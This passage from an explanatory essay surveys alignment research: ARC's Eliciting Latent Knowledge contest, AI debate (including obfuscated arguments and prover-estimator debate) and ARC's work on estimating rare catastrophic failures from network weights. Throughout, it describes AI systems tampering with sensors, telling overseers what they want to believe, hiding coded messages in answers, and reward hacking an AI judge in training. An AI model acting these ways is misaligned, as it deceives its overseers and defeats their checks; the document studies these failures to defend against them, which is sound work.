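A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to run inference over a person's whole model of the world to answer even one simple question, while the translator can look up the answer. The breaker first replies that the lookup could also be slow. If the predictor's net has $10^{13}$ variables, answering a question might require using a large share of them.

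The predictor has already done the hard reasoning, and the translator can reuse it. The builder hopes that this advantage grows as the AI does. The breaker answers that the training questions may not require any hard reasoning that the translator can skip but the simulator can't. For example, an encrypted message would probably stump both. The report describes this counterexample as leaving "much more hope" than the earlier ones, because someone might still find a set of questions that made simulation slow.

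Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor works things out. It predicts the footage last, and the simulator needs that footage, while the translator can read the earlier facts that led to it. So the builder penalizes the reporter for all the computation that went into whatever it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the footage will contain a clue that a person could notice.

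In the breaker's counterexample, the thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera shows a permanent picture of a safe diamond, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it may need much more computation to determine whether they are right. A reporter can save time by stopping at the first good argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will think it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, training may reward it, and the reporter will then label the diamond safe just when the theft is undetectable.

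The builder can also compare answers across many different cases, hoping to find a nonsensical pattern in the simulator's answers. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an innocent-looking sequence of memory accesses, $X$, helps to corrupt the camera. When $X$ happens, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the thief, so the diamond has about a 50% chance of looking safe. People don't understand $X$ and think the two explanations are equally unlikely, so a simulator that starts from the predicted footage splits the 50% evenly. It reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance of a successful defence, but almost no chance of both.

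If the two events were unrelated, both would happen about 6% of the time. Nothing in the vault explains why they should exclude each other like this. The pattern arises because a person who accepts one explanation of the footage no longer needs the other. The translator reports the events 49% and 1% of the time, and both together about 0.5% of the time, as expected if they were unrelated. Penalising unexplained patterns of this kind would favour the translator.

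The breaker suggests a simulator that adjusts its answers to cancel the pattern. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, but the simulator might learn that with little computation from a model halfway between the person's and the predictor's. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls its argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". Of the approaches they had, the authors were most excited by a vaguer one that examines why a reporter's answers are consistent. The translator's answers should be consistent because the predictor's calculations are, whereas the simulator searches for a consistent story.

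### The prize

Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a proposal could win without solving the problem. It earned $5,000 if it got past every counterexample ARC had published, so that a new counterexample would have to assume something new about the world. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea ARC hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

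The rules listed nine features of a world in which ELK seemed especially hard. For example, translation can be arbitrarily complex, the simulator never encounters a hard question, and a reporter can sometimes predict what people will believe before it can determine what is true. Entrants needed a strategy that worked in a world with all nine features, or an argument that the features couldn't occur together.

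The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in January and February 2022, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody received the $50,000 prize.

These were the main families of winning proposals, with what ARC thought was wrong with them.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
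|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | The reporter hides a coded message in its answers |
| Require the answers to change smoothly as the predictor's internal state changes | The state may be a list of sentences, in which adding "not" reverses the meaning |
| Charge the reporter for reading more of the predictor | It can take less reading to learn what people will believe than to learn what is true |
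| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The best compression may come from simulating a person |
| Use the reporter to edit the predictor's state, then see whether its other answers make sense | The reporter treats the edit as a code and simulates a person's answers to match |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may acquire an entirely new way of modelling the world, and a simulator is the cheapest addition |

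More than half of the winning entries that ARC listed by name were in the first family. These proposals assume that a true description of the world should be useful, so another AI should do better with the translator's answers than with the simulator's. The reporter can easily defeat this approach by passing information through its choice of words. ARC thought this trick would almost always be available, and gave only an honourable mention to proposals that it defeated.

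Stronger entries restricted the wording of answers and checked that the answers agreed with one another. ARC could find counterexamples to these only by assuming that the reporter could hide its message in facts that the observations left open, such as, in the extreme case, what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A builder could exclude questions as irrelevant as that one, but whenever tampering is possible, the observations leave many relevant facts open too. These entries won prizes because ARC considered its extra assumption substantial.

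Sam Marks's proposal about smooth answers is motivated by an example in which a thief puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond. The thief takes one second to put it up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames of the camera's video, so nobody can see it happen. The world and the translator's answers have hardly changed since the previous attempt, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". It is hard to define what it means for the world to have hardly changed when you can measure only the predictor's internal state.

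Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant, won an ARC prize for the proposal to edit the predictor's state. So at least one researcher known for work on ideal agents could also contribute to ARC's search for a training strategy with no known counterexample.

One kind of counterexample recurs throughout the results. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, the breaker can add computation to disguise the simulator and still use less than the translator would. When a proposal rewards answers that vary with the predictor's state, the simulator uses that state as a random seed to choose among the worlds a person would consider possible. When a proposal checks the reporter for signs of a human model, the breaker scrambles the simulator's code. When a proposal tries to reach the truth by training on a series of increasingly careful judges, the reporter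 can simulate a judge somewhat more careful than any of them, who still misses some kinds of tampering.

This suggests that penalising a symptom of simulation is unlikely to work unless hiding the symptom takes more resources than the simulator saves. Some winning entries seemed to make the symptom harder to hide. For instance, ARC was not sure that its counterexample to the compression proposal was computationally feasible, and said that the proposal seemed to make a bad reporter's job harder.

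ARC said the number and quality of the submissions surprised it, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had also considered, and it had underestimated how much different people's proposals would converge. It also admitted that it made many fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

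It isn't surprising that many entrants proposed similar ideas, since they had all read the same report, with the same examples and the same advice about which directions looked promising. The convergence could still mean that there are only a few natural ideas to try, which would make the failure of all of them more discouraging.

### Since the contest

No later proposal is known to have survived in the worst case, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The Alignment Research Center later said that another open problem was central to its approach to ELK, namely how to reason formally from the presumption that quantities are independent. The center would have had little reason to look for new foundations if it already had an accepted solution. Its work on that problem led to its research on heuristic explanations and anomaly detection. The research group EleutherAI likewise says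 on its undated project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that there is no surefire way to find out what a trained model believes.

Some obscure proposal may have no known counterexample, but that is weak evidence that it works unless capable people are trying to find one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which judged the contest, announced in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that it did not plan to spend time evaluating proposals made after 15 February 2022, although it might still consider a promising one.

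### Counting refutations

The contest was a better test of the method than Christiano's essay, because other people proposed the strategies. Outsiders can check the refutations. They can follow the arithmetic of the complexity penalty, for example, or see why a thief who tampers with the camera before the theft defeats the penalty on late information. But the public results don't show how many entrants agreed that ARC had refuted their strategies. ARC also looked for the counterexamples, judged the entries and paid the winners.

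It is harder to judge how much progress these steps represented. There are endless ways to train a reporter, so the number ruled out does not show how close a solution is. The same refutations would accumulate whether a solution was one idea away or did not exist. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK was solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's whole picture. The report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard. The contest produced neither a surviving strategy nor a general explanation of why every strategy must fail.

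A more informative measure is how much the breaker has to assume. ARC roughly tracked this by paying for proposals that forced the breaker to make a new assumption. If the breaker needs nine unusual features at once, then eleven, the world in which every proposal fails starts to look less likely. That would reassure a developer who cares about probabilities, but under the worst-case assumption it doesn't matter until the features become implausible or contradict one another. ARC published no estimate of how likely the features were to occur together.

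The partial progress is still considerable. The distinction between the two reporters gives people a precise way to ask whether a model's answer reflects what it has worked out or what its trainers would believe. The problem was not new, and Christiano and colleagues say that researchers at MIRI deserve significant credit for their earlier interest in ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's concepts to ours. The report added a version precise enough for strangers to attack within a few weeks. Christiano and colleagues produced it without first defining agency or honesty, or choosing a decision theory. They argued that it is hard even to say what you want from a solution to such problems until you have a concrete situation that needs one.

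The report offers an imperfect procedure for people who train models. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails will most likely say what a person would have said, so an alarming answer that a person wouldn't have given deserves attention, even if only one reporter gives it. This argument fails if the developers have trained some reporters to be alarming, or to disagree for variety. The authors had not tested the procedure. They thought it might plausibly work in straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to run their own searches or training inside the network.

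They also recommended using debate and similar methods to make the people who check the answers as well informed as possible. Their counterexample about how much effort explanation takes is a reason not to trust those methods too much, even if every assistant is honest.

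## AI debate: a counterexample from experiments and a theorem in reply

ARC recommended debate as a way to keep human raters informed, but researchers had already found a counterexample in 2020 by having people debate each other. Others have since replied with theorems, and in 2026 several groups reported results from training AI debaters.

### How a weak judge could oversee a strong model

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a model by having it debate a copy of itself. Given a question or a proposed action, the two debaters take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so a model that learns to win will learn to be honest.

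*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The writer traces through the function to defend it, the reviewer disputes a step that calls a library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the code.

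Each exchange narrows the dispute. If every claim splits into two, then after ten rounds the judge has to check only one of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ small steps. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The proof in *AI safety via debate* assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the wrong step. The paper reported only a basic experiment, on images, and warned that training could be unsafe even if it would eventually produce an aligned model.

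### One wrong step in a thousand

Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano tried the method with people. Their debaters argued about physics questions before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. At first, dishonest debaters used fairly simple tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to use an ambiguous word and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. To counter this, a new rule let the opponent question a copy of that debater who hadn't seen how the debate continued. With human debaters, a teammate could play the copy.

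Barnes and Christiano then described, in *Debate update*, a tactic they couldn't stop, which they called the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater defends a false answer with a long argument that has very few wrong steps, built so that neither debater knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

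A dishonest debater can use formal logic to argue for a false statement $F$. The debater chooses a statement $A$ that seems equally likely to be true or false, then claims both $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$, which together imply $F$. Exactly one of these claims is wrong, the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true, but nobody who is unsure about $A$ can tell which.

The debater can split each claim $X$ again by choosing another uncertain statement $B$ and claiming $B \Rightarrow X$ and $(B \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$. If $X$ is true, both new claims are true, and if $X$ is false, exactly one of them is false. Ten rounds of splitting turn one false claim into 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

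In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking a random step finds the flaw 0.1% of the time. A judge would need to check 500 different steps to have an even chance of finding it. The honest debater is supposed to lead the judge to the flaw, but here the honest debater has to guess in every round which half of the argument contains it. Narrowing 1,000 steps down to one takes about ten guesses, and all ten are correct in about one debate in a thousand.

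Judges can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look similar. In two of the honest arguments about physics, the debaters had made around 30 claims after writing out less than half of each argument. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A dishonest debater could attack such an argument by saying it must contain a mistake somewhere.

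Barnes and Christiano also give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has factored. A fast test shows that the number has factors without finding them, so an honest debater can argue that it has factors by proving the test works. A dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below $X$ and none above it. Anyone who could reliably say which claim was wrong could factor the number. A judge might notice that factoring is much harder than checking a proof about the test, but the physics arguments contained no such clue.

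They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. In complexity terms, this reduces the promise of debate from PSPACE to MA, in which the judge receives a proof short enough to check directly. It also weakens debate in ordinary cases, because experts can be justifiably confident of things they can't prove to a layperson step by step. Christiano's later failure story about information that assistants cannot reach concerns a similar gap.

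Irving and others had raised the general problem several years before the experiments, which showed that human debaters could often create it in plain language, in ways hard to distinguish from honest play. This failure story was therefore harder to dismiss as implausible than most of those in the ELK report, which nobody had observed.

### Writing the whole argument down

The first reply was to make debaters show all their work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set two requirements. The honest debater should not need much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments should stay fixed however long the computation is. They proved that debate can meet both in several settings, including one where human judgments are partly random. They also formalised the main theorem for that setting in Lean,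 a program that checks proofs.

Under these rules, a debater must write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. An opponent of similar ability can read all 1,000 steps and point to the wrong one, and the person checks only that step. A company could train a model to draft contracts this way while showing human raters the same number of sentences from each contract, however long it is.

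The rules work only if the debaters can write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could judge is far too long to produce. For a programming model, the full version would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The method has therefore advanced little since Barnes and Christiano's work, except that there are now exact theorems about what it can do. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies a related approach in which a model proves its answer to the judge with no opponent.

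### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to splitting claims but gave the second debater an easier job. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates how likely each answer is to be right.
2. Alice splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
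4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

With $k$ rounds still to go, Alice receives

$$\rho^{-k}\,s\,(m-\hat p),$$

and Bob loses the same amount. Here $\hat p$ is the probability Bob gave earlier to the current claim, and $s$ is $1$ if Alice called it too low, $-1$ if too high and $0$ if about right. To find $m$, the rules settle the subclaims by a random draw from Bob's new probabilities, and $m$ is $1$ if the current claim then comes out true and $0$ if it doesn't. In the last round, human judgment determines $m$. The number $\rho$ is greater than 1, so later rounds count for more. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a draw from Bob's first estimate.

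Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 1,000 steps, arranged as three rounds of ten subclaims, with one flaw that neither of them can find. Bob gives each of the first ten subclaims a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01. Even though Bob never finds the flaw, Alice earns very little because she can't point to a substantial error in his probabilities.

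The main theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, in a sense defined below, she can secure an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate of depth $d$, however much computing power Bob has. On the other side, for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

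where more computation for Bob makes $\eta$ smaller. If Alice is right only half the time, Bob can hold her to little more than half of what she could secure by being honest, so training should favour honesty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Bob might need less effort than the bound allows, but the theorem guarantees a reasonable amount only when Alice splits each claim into very few subclaims.

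### Which arguments are stable?

An argument is $\rho$-stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, even if the errors are correlated.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, each has probability $\epsilon = 1/4$ of being wrong, and the majority is certain to change. The probability that the majority changes is therefore $1 = 4 \times \epsilon$, so this argument has $\rho = 4$.

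A mathematical proof that needs all of its $q$ steps is much less stable. Suppose that exactly one step is wrong with probability $q\epsilon$, and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step is then wrong with probability only $\epsilon$, but the conclusion fails with probability $q\epsilon$, so $\rho = q$.

This removes the protocol's advantage. If Bob challenged subclaims at random, training would need about $q^d$ debates to catch a flaw once, or 1,000 debates for three rounds of ten subclaims. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates for a useful signal. For three rounds, that is 64 debates with $\rho = 4$, but with the $\rho$ used in the proof it is 1,000, the same as with random challenges.

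If the developers set $\rho$ lower than a proof requires, Bob can defeat even a correct proof by doubting every step a little. So the new rules stop the dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example, but the honest debater may also lose if their proof depends on every step.

Barnes made this criticism in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She was impressed by the technical work, but said the protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every suspicious argument, and she had wanted a way to keep the honest ones. She had in mind an earlier definition of stability, but the problem with proofs remains under the corrected one.

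Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs of mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for the truth. But a judge may struggle to tell whether the evidence is independent, as when three studies turn out to use the same patients. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often people can find enough independent evidence in practice.

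The theorem also assumes that the two debaters have similar knowledge and abilities. When a commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't, Irving replied that the guarantee holds only if Bob knows what Alice knows. He also agreed that systematic human bias could break the method, since people make the final judgment.

### What happened in training

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide a practical way to train him. It constructs him by gradient descent that uses the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure, because finding those answers could take exponential computation. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a suitable Bob.

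Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both debaters on reading-comprehension questions, starting with models with one billion weights. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. In one transcript from a larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%. Models with three and eight billion weights didn't clearly learn either.

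Guan and Hou attribute the failures to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient descent can learn, and say scale alone doesn't explain them. But they also list small models and short debates among the likely causes. They didn't measure obfuscation, and they say their results don't refute the framework. The experiment gives reason to worry about training, but it reveals little about how the protocol would handle a hidden flaw.

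A simpler kind of debate worked better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. In the debate, Bob criticised the solution before the judge decided. The researchers kept the true answers out of training in both cases so they could use them to measure whether the judge was being fooled.

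Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the team trained her on the true answers. The gain is small, but her accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This is useful for tasks without known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

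Bob learned to fool the judge too. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques until he won on almost every question, so the team limited him to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even then he used bold type and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They can tolerate some dishonesty from Bob because developers keep only Alice's first answer, but they worry that the word limit also stops him from explaining subtle mistakes.

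These debates had one critique, sometimes followed by a rebuttal, and never split an argument into a tree of subclaims, so they didn't test the counterexample that Barnes and Christiano found. The evidence on longer exchanges is also mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that adding a rebuttal could compensate for a weaker judge, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports no benefit from rebuttals on code, logic and mathematics when the critic was free to agree with the solution.

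### Does the theorem meet the original standard?

The theorem is a strong example of checkable progress. The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now among the paper's authors. They could do this without sharing anyone's sense of which stories were plausible, which was the difficulty Rohin Shah had with Christiano's essay. But a correct proof doesn't show whether important questions have stable arguments, and Barnes didn't think the result should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation was a problem.

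Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Under Christiano's standard, though, a strategy also fails if it is uncompetitive. If the best argument for an engineering decision is a long chain of necessary steps, debate may reject the argument, and a rival with a less careful method may act on it. This failure, in which an honest AI loses, is less dangerous than the original one, in which a dishonest AI wins, but it is still a counterexample.

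The theorem doesn't rule out every dangerous failure either. Its conclusion about training is that Alice will answer correctly with probability above $1-5\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0002$, she could still lie on nearly one question in a thousand, and those could be the questions where a lie would gain her the most power. The result also covers only her answers in the debate game, so it doesn't show that she would behave the same way outside it.

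The theorem therefore replaces the original standard with a weaker, clearer one. A breaker who accepts the proof must attack a stated assumption, for example by describing a question with no stable argument or a prover who knows more than the estimator. This comes close to the security mindset, the strictest grade on Daniel Kokotajlo's scale, but nobody has shown that the theorem's assumptions are likely to hold for powerful AI.

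Partial progress has substantial benefits even if nobody satisfies all the assumptions. Researchers can study how often stable arguments exist, and a critic can already make an AI judge harder to exploit on some tasks. For people who train models with an AI judge, the experiments suggest adding a critic, limiting how much it can write, and comparing the judge's verdicts with known answers where those exist.

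Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that developers could use Alice's average payoff to tell whether prover-estimator training had worked. That test requires Bob to be close to the best estimator he could be. If training leaves him as uncertain as Guan and Hou's estimator, a dishonest Alice might earn a high payoff too.

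## ARC's estimation programme: predicting a network without running it

The debate theorem covers only the answers a model gives during a debate. A developer also needs to know what the model would do in situations that never came up in training. After the ELK contest, ARC narrowed its search from a complete training strategy to one component of such a strategy, a way to estimate from a network's weights how often the network would do something catastrophic.

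### Why counting failures is too slow

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a simple plan that needs this component. Developers build a detector $C$ that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They then search for a distribution $D$ of inputs on which the model $M$ fails as often as possible, and at the same time they train $M$ to fail on those inputs as rarely as possible. Both halves of the plan need the failure rate,

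$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[C(M(x))].$$

A model smarter than the detector might fool it, as the thief fools the vault's camera. ARC has mostly set that problem aside to work on estimating the failure rate. The obvious way to estimate it is to run the model on random inputs and count the failures. But if the model fails once in a billion runs, a developer who runs it a million times will almost certainly see no failures, and training will have nothing to correct.

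ARC illustrates the alternative with a catastrophe that requires three conditions. Suppose a bookkeeping assistant would steal only when the accountant is away, the bank's records are offline and a large payment is due, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in $10^{18}$, so you would have to run the assistant about $10^{18}$ times to see one theft. But you can estimate the probability of each condition from about a million samples and multiply the results, which takes only about 3 million samples in total.

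That gives only a rough figure, since a million samples will contain about one example of each condition. With a hundred times as many samples, the estimate would typically be within 20%, and the work would still be negligible compared with $10^{18}$ runs. Multiplying the probabilities also requires some reason to think the conditions are independent, which matters far more than the number of samples. If the three conditions always occurred together, the assistant would steal once in a million runs, a trillion times as often as estimated.

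### Presuming independence

In the 2022 paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there is a general method for making such estimates. To presume independence is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revise the estimate.

Mathematicians often reason this way about questions they can't settle. Near a large number $n$, about one number in $\ln n$ is prime. Suppose you want to estimate how many pairs of primes below a billion differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. If you presume that whether $n$ is prime has no bearing on whether $n+2$ is, the chance that both are prime is $1/(\ln n)^2$, which gives about 2.6 million pairs. But if $n$ is odd, $n+2$ must be odd too. Correcting for this, and for similar effects of 3, 5 and the other primes, raises the estimate to about 3.43 million. The true number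 is 3,424,506.

The same thing happens in a circuit, which combines bits by logical operations. Take

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2)\wedge(x_2 \wedge x_3),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and each bit is 1 half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the presumption gives $1/16$ for the whole expression. But both brackets use $x_2$, and once you take that into account the answer is $1/8$.

ARC also believes that if something happens that the presumption makes wildly unlikely, there must be a structural reason for it. It calls this the no-coincidence principle. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives the example of a random reversible circuit, which shuffles the $2^N$ possible strings of $N$ bits. There are $(2^N)!$ ways to shuffle them, so the chance that such a circuit leaves every string unchanged should be about $1/(2^N)!$. With just five bits, this is less than one in $10^{35}$. If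 you came across a circuit that did it, you would look for an explanation, perhaps that the second half undoes the first.

The no-coincidence principle implies that if the bookkeeper behaves honestly far more often than a crude estimate from its weights predicts, something in those weights explains the difference. If you knew what it was, you could work out whether it would still apply when the accountant was away. Nobody has proved the principle, and ARC treats it as a guide to what should be possible.

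### The matching sampling principle

For several years ARC had no standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough. In 2025 it decided that an estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this is always possible.

Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$ that takes two bit strings, a context $c$ and a random input $x$, and returns a number. For the bookkeeper, $c$ might describe the company and $x$ the rest of the day's events, and the output would be 1 if the assistant steals and 0 otherwise. An estimator $G$ receives the weights, the context, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an explanation $\pi$ of the network's structure, and estimates the network's average output over all values of $x$.

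The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$ at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

1. $G$ runs in time $O\big(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\big)$.
2. Its error satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
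3. $G$ is mechanistic.

For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $G$ may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. Averaging 10,000 random runs instead would give an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by 10,000, which is the bound in the second condition.

The Alignment Research Center expects the explanation to be in a formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as hard to read. It isn't meant for people, whereas most research on interpreting networks looks for partial explanations that a person can understand.

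ARC's first version of the principle had no context $c$, so the explanation could simply contain the network's average output, and $G$ could copy it without using any structure. Adding $c$ prevents this because the explanation has to be the same for every $c$. If $c$ has 100 bits, there are $2^{100}$ possible contexts, far too many for the explanation to contain an answer for each. ARC requires accuracy only on average over random contexts, since $c$ might itself be a complicated program that $\pi$ can't explain in advance.

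ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer describes it as a rule against assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. He illustrates it with the function behind Pólya's conjecture, $\lambda(i)$, which equals $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if odd. Suppose you want the average of $\lambda$ over the numbers up to $2^{30}$, and you check 1,000 of them at random and get $+1$ for 520 and $-1$ for 480.

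Sampling gives an estimate of $40/1000 = 0.04$. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the two cases are equally common and that each number's case is independent of the others. The 1,000 checks then give no information about the unchecked numbers, so the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about $0.00000004$. The mechanistic estimate is much better here, because the even cases outnumber the odd ones by only one up to the point where that conjecture first fails, which is not far below $2^{30}$.

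But the same caution makes the estimate less accurate when a network has structure that nobody has pointed out. If a network returned 1 on every input, a mechanistic estimator with no explanation of that pattern could check a hundred inputs and still barely change its starting guess, whereas a sampler would be right immediately.

ARC argues, roughly as follows, that a good enough explanation always exists. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 on 49% of inputs, while a naive estimate gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap, which is far too large to be chance across $2^{100}$ inputs. One possible reason is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which an explanation could include. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation that lists those ten bits, the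 estimator could run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. These are only two cases, and the principle covers every computation.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a 2026 paper by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, uses chess to illustrate how bold ARC's aim is. If it were achieved, you could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play.

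### Finding the explanation

An explanation can help a developer only if someone can find it, so ARC has another version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm $T$ uses a random seed $s$, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, to produce the weights $T(s)$. An explaining algorithm $E$ uses the same seed to produce the explanation $E(s)$, and may take at most a constant factor longer than $T$. The estimator must then be as accurate as sampling when its error is averaged over both seeds and contexts.

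In practice $E$ would run alongside training and add to the explanation whenever gradient descent added structure to the network. If this took as long as training, the alignment tax would be 100%. That may be small compared with avoiding catastrophe, as the Alignment Research Center says, but it is a lot for a firm whose competitor skips this step. The bound also allows any constant factor, so a method could satisfy it whether it doubled the computation or multiplied it by a hundred.

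The estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. ARC accepts this because the training algorithm might try many settings of the weights and keep one whose average output is unusual only because the algorithm selected it. An explaining algorithm with access to the selection process could report the selection but couldn't give a short proof of it. Requiring proof would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the number of weights, which is infeasible for a network with billions of them.

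### Matching sampling isn't enough

Even if the principle is true, it doesn't guarantee good estimates of rare catastrophes. Suppose a network returns 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The variance is then about $p$, so the principle allows a typical error of $\varepsilon\sqrt p$, which is $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$ as a fraction of the true value. If $p$ is one in a billion, the estimator may need as much time as a billion runs of the network to make its error as small as $p$, and sampling would do equally well in that time.

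ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling would do much better on networks with a lot of structure, as in the example of the three conditions. It expects trained networks to have this structure. That expectation isn't part of the principle, but the plan for preventing catastrophes depends on it.

ARC also conjectured that some mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better than sampling. The expected squared error after $t$ random runs is proportional to $1/t$, so the sum of these errors over $t = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ grows logarithmically, without limit. Under the conjecture, a mechanistic estimator could keep the corresponding sum finite.

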